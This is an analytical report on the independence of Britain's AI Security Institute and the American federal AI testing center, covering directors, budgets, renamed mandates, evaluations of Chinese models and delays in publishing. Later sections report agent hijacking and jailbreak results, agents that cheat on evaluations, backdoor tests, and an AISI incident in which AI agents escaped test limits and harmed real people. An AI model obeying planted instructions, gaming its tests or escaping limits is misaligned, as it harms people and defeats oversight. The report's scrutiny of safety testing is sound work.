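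In October Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that about six months earlier, around the time of the Burns affair, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The three senior staff whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them.

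By the end of November Cairncross had lost his post too. The Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* gives no official reason, but cites a person familiar with the change who said Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job. Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues and with people in the technology industry over how to increase oversight of the leading models without burdensome regulation. Both could have contributed. Senators had raised his lack of cyber experience before they confirmed him, so the complaint about credentials was at least not new. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been chief information officer at the Defense Department. She presumably inherits his share in running the center, which would give its staff yet another new superior.

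### British appointments

Ian Hogarth has chaired the British unit since June 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government appointed him. The Labour prime ministers Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham both kept him in the post. This continuity is evidence that the unit is independent in practice, or at least that governments have shown restraint. The first director of the American unit left less than three weeks after a new president took office.

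The post of director has been less settled. In September 2025 the government appointed an interim director, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's communications intelligence agency. By November 2026 AISI had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham. An interim director is in a weak position to resist a minister, who can let the appointment run out without dismissing anyone. But a career intelligence official may have other posts to go to and so less to fear. A background at GCHQ also seems more likely to bring a habit of secrecy than a wish to protect the AI industry.

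Ministers and officials in the executive fill these posts. When Jade Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair in September 2026, the Cabinet Office announced the change. The legislation that ministers signaled in January 2025 to put the body on a statutory footing would be the natural place to set fixed terms and limit dismissals. Without such an act, any protection has to come from individual contracts and general civil service rules.

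British civil servants normally keep their jobs when the government changes, whereas a new American president appoints several thousand people. A permanent official at AISI therefore has some job protection that an American director lacks. A chair from outside the civil service, such as Hogarth, probably has less. Even a permanent official's protection is limited, because a minister who cannot easily dismiss him may still be able to move him to other work.

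### Money and staff

The United States gives its center far less money than Britain gives AISI, but published estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press puts the center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reported in July that AISI had "almost six times" the center's funding.

Both ratios can be right, because they use different American figures. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million that Congress appropriates each year. Transformer added a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology projects. The center receives the loan over two years, so it adds $5 million a year and brings the total to $15 million. A British budget equivalent to about $85 million would fit both comparisons:

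- $85 million ÷ $10 million = 8.5, or "about eight times"
- $85 million ÷ $15 million = 5.7, or "almost six times"

The $85 million is inferred from the two ratios and is not an official figure. The larger ratio is the better guide to the long run because the center's funding falls back to $10 million after the two years unless Congress approves more, and an agency normally has to repay a loan. Transformer's comparison also predates the additional £120 million that the Treasury promised AISI in October.

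AISI has more than three times the center's staff, according to Transformer. Its budget is less than six times as large, so it has less than twice as much money per employee. Much of the British advantage is in staff numbers, which allow AISI to test more models in the weeks before a release. The rest of the extra money can go on higher pay, outside specialists and computing power.

In the United States, Congress decides the center's appropriation each year, so a cut normally takes effect when the new financial year begins in October. The House Appropriations Committee also caps what a bill may authorize for the center, currently at $20 million. Congress has less control over the loan, which executive officials administer and which makes up a third of this year's funding. The executive can also weaken the center without cutting its budget, by leaving posts empty or transferring senior staff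 within weeks, as it planned to do in October.

In Britain, the Treasury sets the Cabinet Office's budget, and ministers divide it among the department's activities. Parliament votes on the department's budget as a whole, so ministers could probably shrink AISI's share during the year without a separate vote. AISI has a much larger budget than the center, but that budget depends more directly on the goodwill of ministers.

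A growing budget can also make people cautious, because they have more to lose. AISI is slight evidence against this. In late November, only weeks after the Treasury had promised the additional money, its directors sent Burnham their blunt letter warning about advanced AI. They evidently did not think it would endanger the money. But the letter concerned AI in general, not one British company.

### Neglect or intent

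A small budget or an empty post does not by itself prove that a government is trying to keep a unit quiet. This follows from the counterfactual test, which holds the unit's resources constant. A poorly funded unit finds less about every company, including those its government dislikes. A minister who threatened to cut the budget over a particular finding, however, would clearly compromise the unit's independence.

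The planned layoffs of 2025 look like a general purge that took no account of what the institute did. Fortune pointed out that the same rule put at risk another NIST office, which administered subsidies for making semiconductors in the United States. That office existed to strengthen American industry, so a government trying to protect its AI companies from testers would be unlikely to choose a method that also hit it. However, the subsidy program dated from Joe Biden's presidency and so had little support in the new administration.

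The American government does not appear to have deliberately underfunded its center either. Somebody in the executive arranged a loan that raised the center's funding by half. OpenAI, one of the largest firms whose models the center tests, also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, though it may have its own reasons for wanting a stronger federal tester.

Neglect is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a director, because the White House paid close attention to the center in 2026. It reportedly removed one director within days, two of its officials helped manage the center, and it planned to move three of the center's senior staff into its own offices.

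Good candidates may have refused to lead the center after seeing what happened to Burns, or the autumn reorganization may have delayed the choice. The most likely explanation is that Commerce and the White House could not agree on who should control the center, and therefore on who should lead it.

A wish to stay ahead of rivals would, if anything, favor a quick appointment. Khanna complained to Lutnick that the vacancy left the government less able to assess Chinese models, which he thought might be only three to six months behind the American ones. He mentioned Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In July the center and AISI had found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. An administration that wants to beat China has good reason to want such tests done well. It has less reason to want an equally strong director testing American models,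 so competitiveness goals could also weigh against the appointment.

Two sets of records would help to separate these explanations. One is the list of candidates for director, showing who rejected each one and the reason given. The other is the center's budget request, alongside the amount that the Commerce Department and the White House passed on to Congress. If the center received the $10 million it asked for, nobody withheld money from it. The case for intent would be much stronger if it asked for $50 million and an official cut the request after an unwelcome test.

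## Names, mandates and the choice of what to test

A government can influence a safety unit by changing what it studies, without interfering with its staff, money or results. Suppose a unit has 100 weeks of testers' time a year and spends 40 on cyberattacks, 40 on weapons and 20 on whether AI hiring tools discriminate by race. A minister then removes discrimination from the mandate, and the 20 weeks go to cyberattacks. The unit's reports stay accurate, and those on cyberattacks probably improve. But if Calder, the invented British developer, then sells a hiring tool that rejects qualified black applicants because of their race, the unit will no longer be running the tests that could detect it.

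Not every such change is interference, because no unit can test everything and ministers answer to voters for how they spend public money. Under the counterfactual test, a change counts against independence only if the government would have chosen different subjects without a stake in the success of its AI companies.

### What each change removed and added

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained it in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the first American change in June 2025. The second followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, and by 24 November the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, had the new name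 and mandate. The quotations in the table come from these texts and from announcements by DSIT and the US Department of Commerce.

| Change | Removed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025: Safety to Security | Bias: AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, risks "from the models themselves" | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed" |
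| US, June 2025: Safety to Standards and Innovation | Watermarking; risks to consumers and the labor market | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | "the state of international AI competition"; opposing foreign regulation; "US dominance of international AI standards" |
| US, autumn 2026: AI to Super Intelligence | The term "AI" | All six tasks of 2025 | The term "SI" |

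### Security without bias

Kyle promised in Munich that the "work of the AI Security Institute won't change". According to the same press release, the institute would not focus on bias, although its 2023 founding paper had listed bias among the societal harms it would test for. Both statements can be true only if AISI had done little about bias in its first 15 months. Ian Hogarth, its chair, implied this when he said in the announcement that it had focused on security from the start.

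Kyle's decision to rule out freedom of speech is stranger, because the founding paper did not include it among its four areas. He was apparently promising to stop something that AISI had never planned to do. He may have been thinking of listeners in Washington, since Vice President JD Vance attacked European limits on speech at the same conference on the same day. Kyle told the committee that the change brought AISI into line with what the public expected of such a body.

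He also told the committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supported ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems, and another program promoted methods for checking that organizations adopt AI responsibly. So the government did not abandon the subject, but a program that supports outside projects is a poor substitute for the early access to unreleased models that companies gave AISI.

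The press release listed only dangers from people who misuse AI, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, so a reader could have concluded that AISI would no longer study models that escape human control. Kyle corrected this impression in his letter. He cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that the government must not ignore risks from the models themselves.

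AISI's publications support him on this point. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the renaming, has a chapter on loss of control, with tests of whether models could copy themselves. Another chapter covers effects on society, including political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, but bias has no chapter of its own. Burnham's warning about self-improving AI, days after AISI's letter of November 2026, also suggests that loss of control stayed on AISI's agenda. Kyle's promise therefore held for loss of control and at least some work on society, but not for bias as a separate subject. The chapter list doesn't show how many testers worked on each subject, so work on society may still have shrunk.

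The letter also shows that a minister could directly set AISI's program. Kyle told the committee that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any source, writing that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." This instruction widened the range of tests and favored no country, but a successor could have used the same power to narrow that range.

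Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was worried about military use of AI. The government's renamed institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory while AI companies were seeking national security work for their models. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for growth. Her concern would apply even to a government with no AI industry to promote, since a ministry that has already decided to buy a system also has a reason to want a favourable evaluation.

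### Two American renamings

The first American institute had a broader purpose. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in March 2024 that its vision centered on reducing the risks of models, with a focus on watermarks that would let people tell synthetic content from real, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. It also worked with allied governments. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the old mandate also covered risks for consumers and the labor market. None of this appears in the six tasks Lutnick gave the center in June 2025.

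The Commerce Department justified the change as a way to use its scientific and industrial expertise to understand AI systems and find their weaknesses. Lutnick was more combative, complaining that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He named no test or rule of the old institute that had limited them. The institute had no power to regulate, so his complaint applies more to other parts of the Biden administration's policy than to the testers.

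The new mandate requires the center to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and this wording could steer what it tests. A tester can demonstrate in an afternoon that a model writes working attack code, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future model would resist its operators. A superior who dislikes such work can therefore object that the risk isn't demonstrable. The center could reply that the words "such as" allow it to test for risks that aren't on the list.

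The center also has a specific task of looking for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. Backdoors are functions that someone has concealed in a model and can trigger later. An American model can have one too, because an employee or an intruder could plant it. The center may look for backdoors in American models under its general task of evaluating national security risks, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

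The center's research was not limited to the listed examples. Its page features a post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a subject close to loss of control, since a model that games its tests can look safer or more able than it is. Work on bias also continued elsewhere in NIST, at least formally. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 outside organizations. One of the consortium's six new task groups still covers bias and the limitations of generative tools. NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements since founding it in 2024, so outsiders can't easily check whether the task group does any work.

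The newest name, "Super Intelligence", comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order that Donald Trump signed on 29 September. The order, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), says the government's terminology should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and its "limitless opportunities" for Americans. Yadav's *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* quotes a further argument from the order, that current systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The White House fact sheet issued with the order, which the Azerbaijani news site 1news.az gives in Russian in *Белый дом*, states a more practical aim, which is to keep departments focused on expanding the technology's capabilities and uses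 for the benefit of the economy and American life.

The motive behind this name was openly promotional, but it was not aimed at the testers, since the order covers the whole executive branch. By the next afternoon, NIST had retitled its topic page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017). NSF's *Super Intelligence* shows the same change at the National Science Foundation, which funds research. The center's six tasks stayed almost word for word the same. According to TechRadar, the order for now defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence.

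That could change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new federal definition. Kratsios is also one of the two officials whom Lutnick reportedly invited to help manage the center. A definition that covers only systems above some level of capability could remove smaller models from the mandate, which now refers only to "SI systems".

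The word also makes it harder to write clearly about loss of control. Researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. A federal tester who believes a model is approaching that point now has to warn about it when every chatbot is already called super intelligent.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

Of all the center's work, its tests of Chinese models can most directly serve competition. In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan directed the center to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first large report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out on 30 September. The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of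 test tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. The testers also measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on the American frontier models, and in a simulated environment they sent phishing emails and stole login details. The testers also tried jailbreaking, which means phrasing a request to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the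 American models.

Other results had less to do with safety. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick drew a wider conclusion than the tests could support. "American AI dominates," he said, and he called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But the testers had examined one company from one country, and their findings don't apply to French or British models. Lutnick's phrase "adversary AI" also appeared in the press, for example in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). A buyer in a third country who read only his remarks would have seen an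 argument for buying American AI, backed by the authority of a standards agency.

The design is also open to criticism. The headline price comparison uses only one of the four American models, and a comparison with the other three might look different. To measure propaganda, the testers counted Chinese government narratives, but the published findings contain no equivalent count of false claims that flatter the American government. Outsiders can't repeat the private benchmarks, although the center has a decent reason to keep them private, since developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. The testers were generous to DeepSeek in one respect, because they used its most secure model for both main security comparisons.

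The security results would probably have been much the same if the United States had no AI industry. Companies and agencies were putting DeepSeek's models into their products, and they needed to know how easily an attacker could take over an agent. The sections on price and market share are harder to explain as safety work. A safety unit might track downloads to see how far a risky model has spread, but a model's price matters mainly to its competitors and customers.

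Later reports were drier and, on capability, less flattering to American companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model, released in November 2025, was the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, judged that this model, also Chinese, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it appeared in June. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its numerical parameters, so anyone can run it on their own machines.) GLM-5.2 was about six months behind American models in general capabilities, where it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about four months behind in cyber capabilities, where it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The results on safeguards were mixed, but NIST (2026) reported that the model seemed potentially more robust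 against hijacking and jailbreaking than other Chinese open-weight models.

A unit ordered to prove that America dominates would probably not have written this report. But a finding that China is close behind can also serve competitiveness goals, because it supports demands for fewer rules and more investment. Officials who want to promote the industry can therefore use either result, "far behind" or "catching up", so how they use the finding needs watching as much as the finding itself.

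In July 2026 the center and AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In 41 tasks on the engine that executes JavaScript in Chrome, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 set a new record for open-weight models and helped with attacks "without pushback".

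TechInformed lists limits of that comparison. The testers ran the closed American models without the system-level safeguards that customers get. They could run only some of the tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and the estimate of its overall ability was less certain because it used only ExploitBench. The American lead in this test is also a lead in dangerous ability, which a safety unit would normally report as a concern.

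There are good reasons to think these tests are more than trade policy. Open-weight models can't be recalled, and NIST points out that whoever hosts one can get around its safeguards, however robust. Private researchers were also worried. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites separate evaluations of GLM-5.2 by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, and reports that the model cost roughly half as much to run as American rivals of similar ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai decided to hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai had no reason to help Lutnick sell American software. AISI's part in the K3 tests also makes a purely American motive less likely, though Britain has its own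 AI companies to promote.

The bigger problem is an imbalance in what the center publishes. Before June 2025, the American institute published results from pre-release tests of American models that it ran jointly with AISI. Since then, most of the center's detailed public evaluations have covered Chinese models, although it has tested many American ones. Even if each report is fair to the model it covers, readers can get a distorted picture, because they see DeepSeek's flaws in detail and those of its American rivals mostly when the companies choose to mention them.

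### Growth, judgment or survival

A government might change a unit's mandate because it wants the industry to grow, because it believes some risks matter more than others, or because the unit must describe its work in terms that those in power favor if it is to survive. These motives can combine, and the combination differs across the three changes.

Growth policy best explains what Lutnick added in 2025. No theory about the dangers of AI implies that testers should argue against other countries' regulations or secure American dominance of standards. The growth explanation is weaker in Britain. DSIT promised that the revitalized institute would drive the uptake of AI, and bias is an awkward subject for firms that sell AI for hiring or lending. But AISI kept the tests most likely to delay a major launch, and a government that mainly wanted to spare companies trouble would have cut those first.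 Records of companies complaining about bias tests shortly before February 2025 would make the growth explanation much stronger.

Kyle's explanation for the British change deserves some credit. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and he moved the work on bias elsewhere. The cyber incidents and Chinese releases of 2026 make the emphasis on security look sensible, but they don't prove that his motive was good. The best evidence for his explanation would be a proposal to drop bias that AISI's own scientists wrote before the American election of November 2024. It would also help to know whether the department gave its bias programs more money when AISI stopped working on the subject. If the department simply neglected it, the stated priorities were partly an excuse.

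If the institute was renamed to help it survive, its language should have changed a lot and its work only a little. Much of the American record fits this pattern. In May 2025, days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The planned name still contained the word "safety", which somebody then removed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the result as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". The institute had come close to losing most of its staff that February, so its defenders had good reason to accept a new label. Emails in which the staff themselves suggested the words "innovation"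 or "leadership" would settle whether the new name was a survival tactic.

The June 2025 change was probably both a way for the center to survive and a growth policy. The testers kept their core work, and in exchange the center took on tasks that served the industry. As a result, a secretary who wants a comparison of American and Chinese prices no longer needs to pressure anyone, because international competition is now part of the center's job. The DeepSeek report came out less than four months after the new mandate.

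The center changed its name in 2026 under an order that applied to every agency, because the president wanted a more attractive word for AI. The new federal definition and the center's choice of models for its backdoor tests will be more informative than the name. If the center looks for hidden functions in American models as hard as in Chinese ones, the wording of its mandate has done little harm.

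## Control over publication

If the US center found a hidden function in an American model, the public would hear of it only if somebody released the result. The company that supplied the model, the security agencies, the parent department and the people around the head of government can all delay that release. Each may have good reasons, so it is hard to tell whether a delay protects the public or an industry.

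### From a finished test to a public page

A finding passes through roughly five steps, and somebody can hold it up at each of them.

| Step | Who can delay or stop it in the UK | Who can delay or stop it in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Company comment | The company, by refusing access to its next model | The same |
| Security review | Officials responsible for the secret information used in a test | The same; the NSA has a leading role in cyber assessments since June 2026 |
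| Departmental clearance | The Cabinet Office (DSIT before July 2026) | NIST and the Commerce Department |
| Notice to political leaders | The AI minister and the prime minister | The White House |
| Release | AISI, on its own website | NIST, on its website |

The British entries are partly inferred from AISI's place in the Cabinet Office, because its founding paper does not specify who decides what to share.

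The American rules for companies are only partly public. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the US institute's first agreements, made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, as a framework for access to major new models before and after release. According to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, those support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. The announcement does not mention the publication of results or a company's right to read a draft, and NIST has apparently not released the agreements. A company has little need for a written veto, because it can refuse access to its next model.

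Some delay before publication is sensible. If Calder, the invented developer, needs three weeks to repair the safeguards that failed in 18 of 20 attempts, publishing earlier would alert attackers to a weakness they could still exploit. AISI should allow any company those three weeks. Calder might then ask for a fourth week so that the report comes out after the launch publicity. If AISI agreed because ministers had a stake in the launch, the extra week would be evidence against its independence.

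Security reviewers also have a strong case, because a public report can help attackers even without the exact prompts, for instance by naming the model that is best at breaking into networks. Reviewers can often cut such details and keep the conclusion. But the American agreements also support testing in classified environments, and a result from a classified test stays secret until an authorized official releases it. The decision to test there can therefore make a result secret before anyone knows what it is.

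Political leaders need some warning of a release because journalists will ask them about it the same day, but a warning also gives them a chance to object. Andy Burnham used his influence in favor of openness when he asked for AISI's November 2026 letter to be published. He could presumably also ask for a delay, and outsiders would be much less likely to hear about it.

### The halt to American reports

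NIST announced the center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported them on 6 May. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details from its website and, according to Transformer, did not explain why. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article of 9 June carried by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order.

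The removal concealed little, since the trade press had covered the agreements and a press-release service kept a copy of the text. The text praised the collaborations and contained nothing that would hurt a company. Most likely, the White House didn't want the center to present itself as the industry's testing partner while officials were still deciding who should have that role.

Donald Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand. His former AI czar, David Sacks, had reportedly raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June. BGR calls the final text a scaled-back version. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found it nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, so either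 the cuts were small or the leaked draft already contained them. One dispute was over how long the government could examine a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The order allows up to 30 days. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

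Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put three bodies in charge of assessing frontier models: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination. The three bodies had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when designing the process, but the order does not list Commerce among those the NSA director consults on the determination. It never mentions the center.

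Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. It also allows companies to attach nondisclosure and intellectual-property conditions when they give the government access. Companies could have legitimate reasons for these conditions, but nondisclosure terms may limit what officials can tell the public.

The Journal's unnamed sources said that within about a week of the signing, Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented the order. Transformer also reported the halt in July, and two people familiar with the center told it that testing was continuing.

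The order did not require the center to stop publishing, and it provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives no reason to withhold a report on biological weapons or on a model that resists its operators. The 60 days ended on 1 August, yet in November the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research. Unless the agencies were very late, implementing the order cannot fully explain the lack of publications.

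The center still published some assessments. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out in July, about a month after news of the halt. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with UK AISI, came out on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. The report names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but none of the American models, so readers can't tell which companies made the models that did much better. It also doesn't show how well the American safeguards work, because the testers had switched off the system-level ones.

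### The two letters from Congress

In a letter on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let the center keep working alongside the security agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued for openness on competitiveness grounds, writing that published findings help American researchers and companies and that the center's reports on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

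Budd also wrote that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. His reading goes a little beyond the text, which clearly gives the director only the decision about covered models and leaves the sharing to the agencies together. If officials read the order as Budd did, an intelligence agency controls the release of the government's cyber assessments.

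In a 13 August letter from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, Representative Ro Khanna raised the departures of two directors and also asked Lutnick to justify the removed announcement and the blocked reports. He was also worried that the center had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan directed it to study both. He asked whether it would test future Chinese models for them.

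The Associated Press wrote in November that Congress had started asking about the missing reports, but it did not mention a reply. Lutnick or the White House may have replied privately. Neither letter asks for a particular result about an American model. In both, much of the case for publishing depends on what the center can reveal about Chinese models.

### Turf, secrecy and growth

The Journal's sources describe the halt mainly as a struggle over who tests AI models. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to play a bigger part in evaluations, and the order was a victory for them. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies were using the halt to gain more say, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work the center was already doing. A national security memo the White House published the same week discussed AI threats and mentioned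 security officials but not the center. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

Sacks and other White House advisers warned instead that overzealous testing, whoever did it, could slow deployment and hinder innovation. This is a competitiveness argument, but it applied to the NSA's new process at least as much as to the center. The officials who reportedly ordered the halt disagreed with these advisers and wanted security to count for more.

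OpenAI's behavior also suggests that the halt was not a favor to the industry. The company called for a better-funded center and talked to officials about preserving the center's power, which it probably would not have done if it had feared the center's reports. But OpenAI may have preferred a civilian tester it knew. According to the Journal, analysts expected companies to worry that national security officials would find their models risky and slow releases.

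A government with no AI companies to promote could easily have ordered the same halt, because intelligence agencies everywhere prefer secrecy and officials compete for responsibility. The missing propaganda results support this view, because a report that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party claims helps American companies sell their own models. An administration guided mainly by competitiveness would have kept publishing such reports. On this evidence, secrecy and rivalry between officials explain the order to stop better than growth policy does.

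Growth policy may still help explain what the center published afterwards. The center continued to name Chinese models when it published their weaknesses, but kept the American models in the Kimi K3 report anonymous. This pattern helps American companies whatever its cause. Security officials could have produced it without thinking about sales, if they regarded the abilities of American models as secrets and those of Chinese models as useful warnings. The wording of the original instruction would help show whether growth policy played a part, especially if it contained an exception for Chinese models and a reason for it.

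### Guidance is easier to publish than findings

On 16 October 2026 the center published guidance jointly with two of the agencies the June order had put in charge. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, systems that act on their own toward a goal. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks the limits its operator set. Under the guidance, developers should be able to shut such agents down, keep the evidence and check containment before restarting.

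The guidance shows that the center could still publish in the autumn on a subject close to loss of control, although its permission to do so may have depended on the security agencies that shared the work. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance draws on the center's experience of testing frontier models and their safeguards. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST had also published a longer plan for incident management after a workshop with more than 400 participants.

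But general guidance doesn't assess any particular company's product. If the British government published advice on Calder's launch day that all developers should test their safeguards, Calder could welcome the advice and carry on with the launch. A report that Calder's own safeguards had failed might lose it customers, lead investors to ask questions and embarrass the prime minister. A government that wants to protect a company therefore has a strong reason to stop such a report but little reason to stop general advice, so the October guidance is weak evidence that the center could publish an unwelcome finding.

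The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. The center's October guidance resembles those standards but is voluntary. A buyer who wants to know which model is safer needs published test results, more like those from the crash tests.

Companies may still find the guidance inconvenient. The National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, which could matter in contracts and lawsuits. The guidance also asks companies to report incidents and near misses voluntarily to the center and the NSA, after making any legally required reports, and to inform the public "when and where required". The National Law Review's summary mentions no promise by the agencies to publish what companies tell them. The government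 could therefore become much better informed without the public learning anything more.

Some findings can also reach the public through a private partner. In October the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and that they often answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. This result reflects poorly on the industry, and the White House doesn't appear to have blocked its release. But Scale chose what to release, and the public still didn't get the center's own judgment of a named American model.

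### AISI's reports after its move

AISI continued to publish after Burnham moved it to the Cabinet Office on 20 July. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems eight days after the move. About a week later, AISI disclosed that agents built on two leading American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken harmful actions against real people and organizations without being told to. The Mythos 5 agents took nearly all of these actions. In the most serious case, a person outside AISI spotted the problem and refused to cooperate. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) quotes a description of the behavior as "novel and potentially deceptive".

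The disclosure was quick and named both companies. It also embarrassed AISI, since the agents had escaped the limits of its own test. But AISI would have struggled to keep the incident secret because people outside government had dealt with the agents, and a leak would have made AISI look much worse than its own statement did. A finding from an ordinary test, known only to the testers and the company, would have been easier to withhold.

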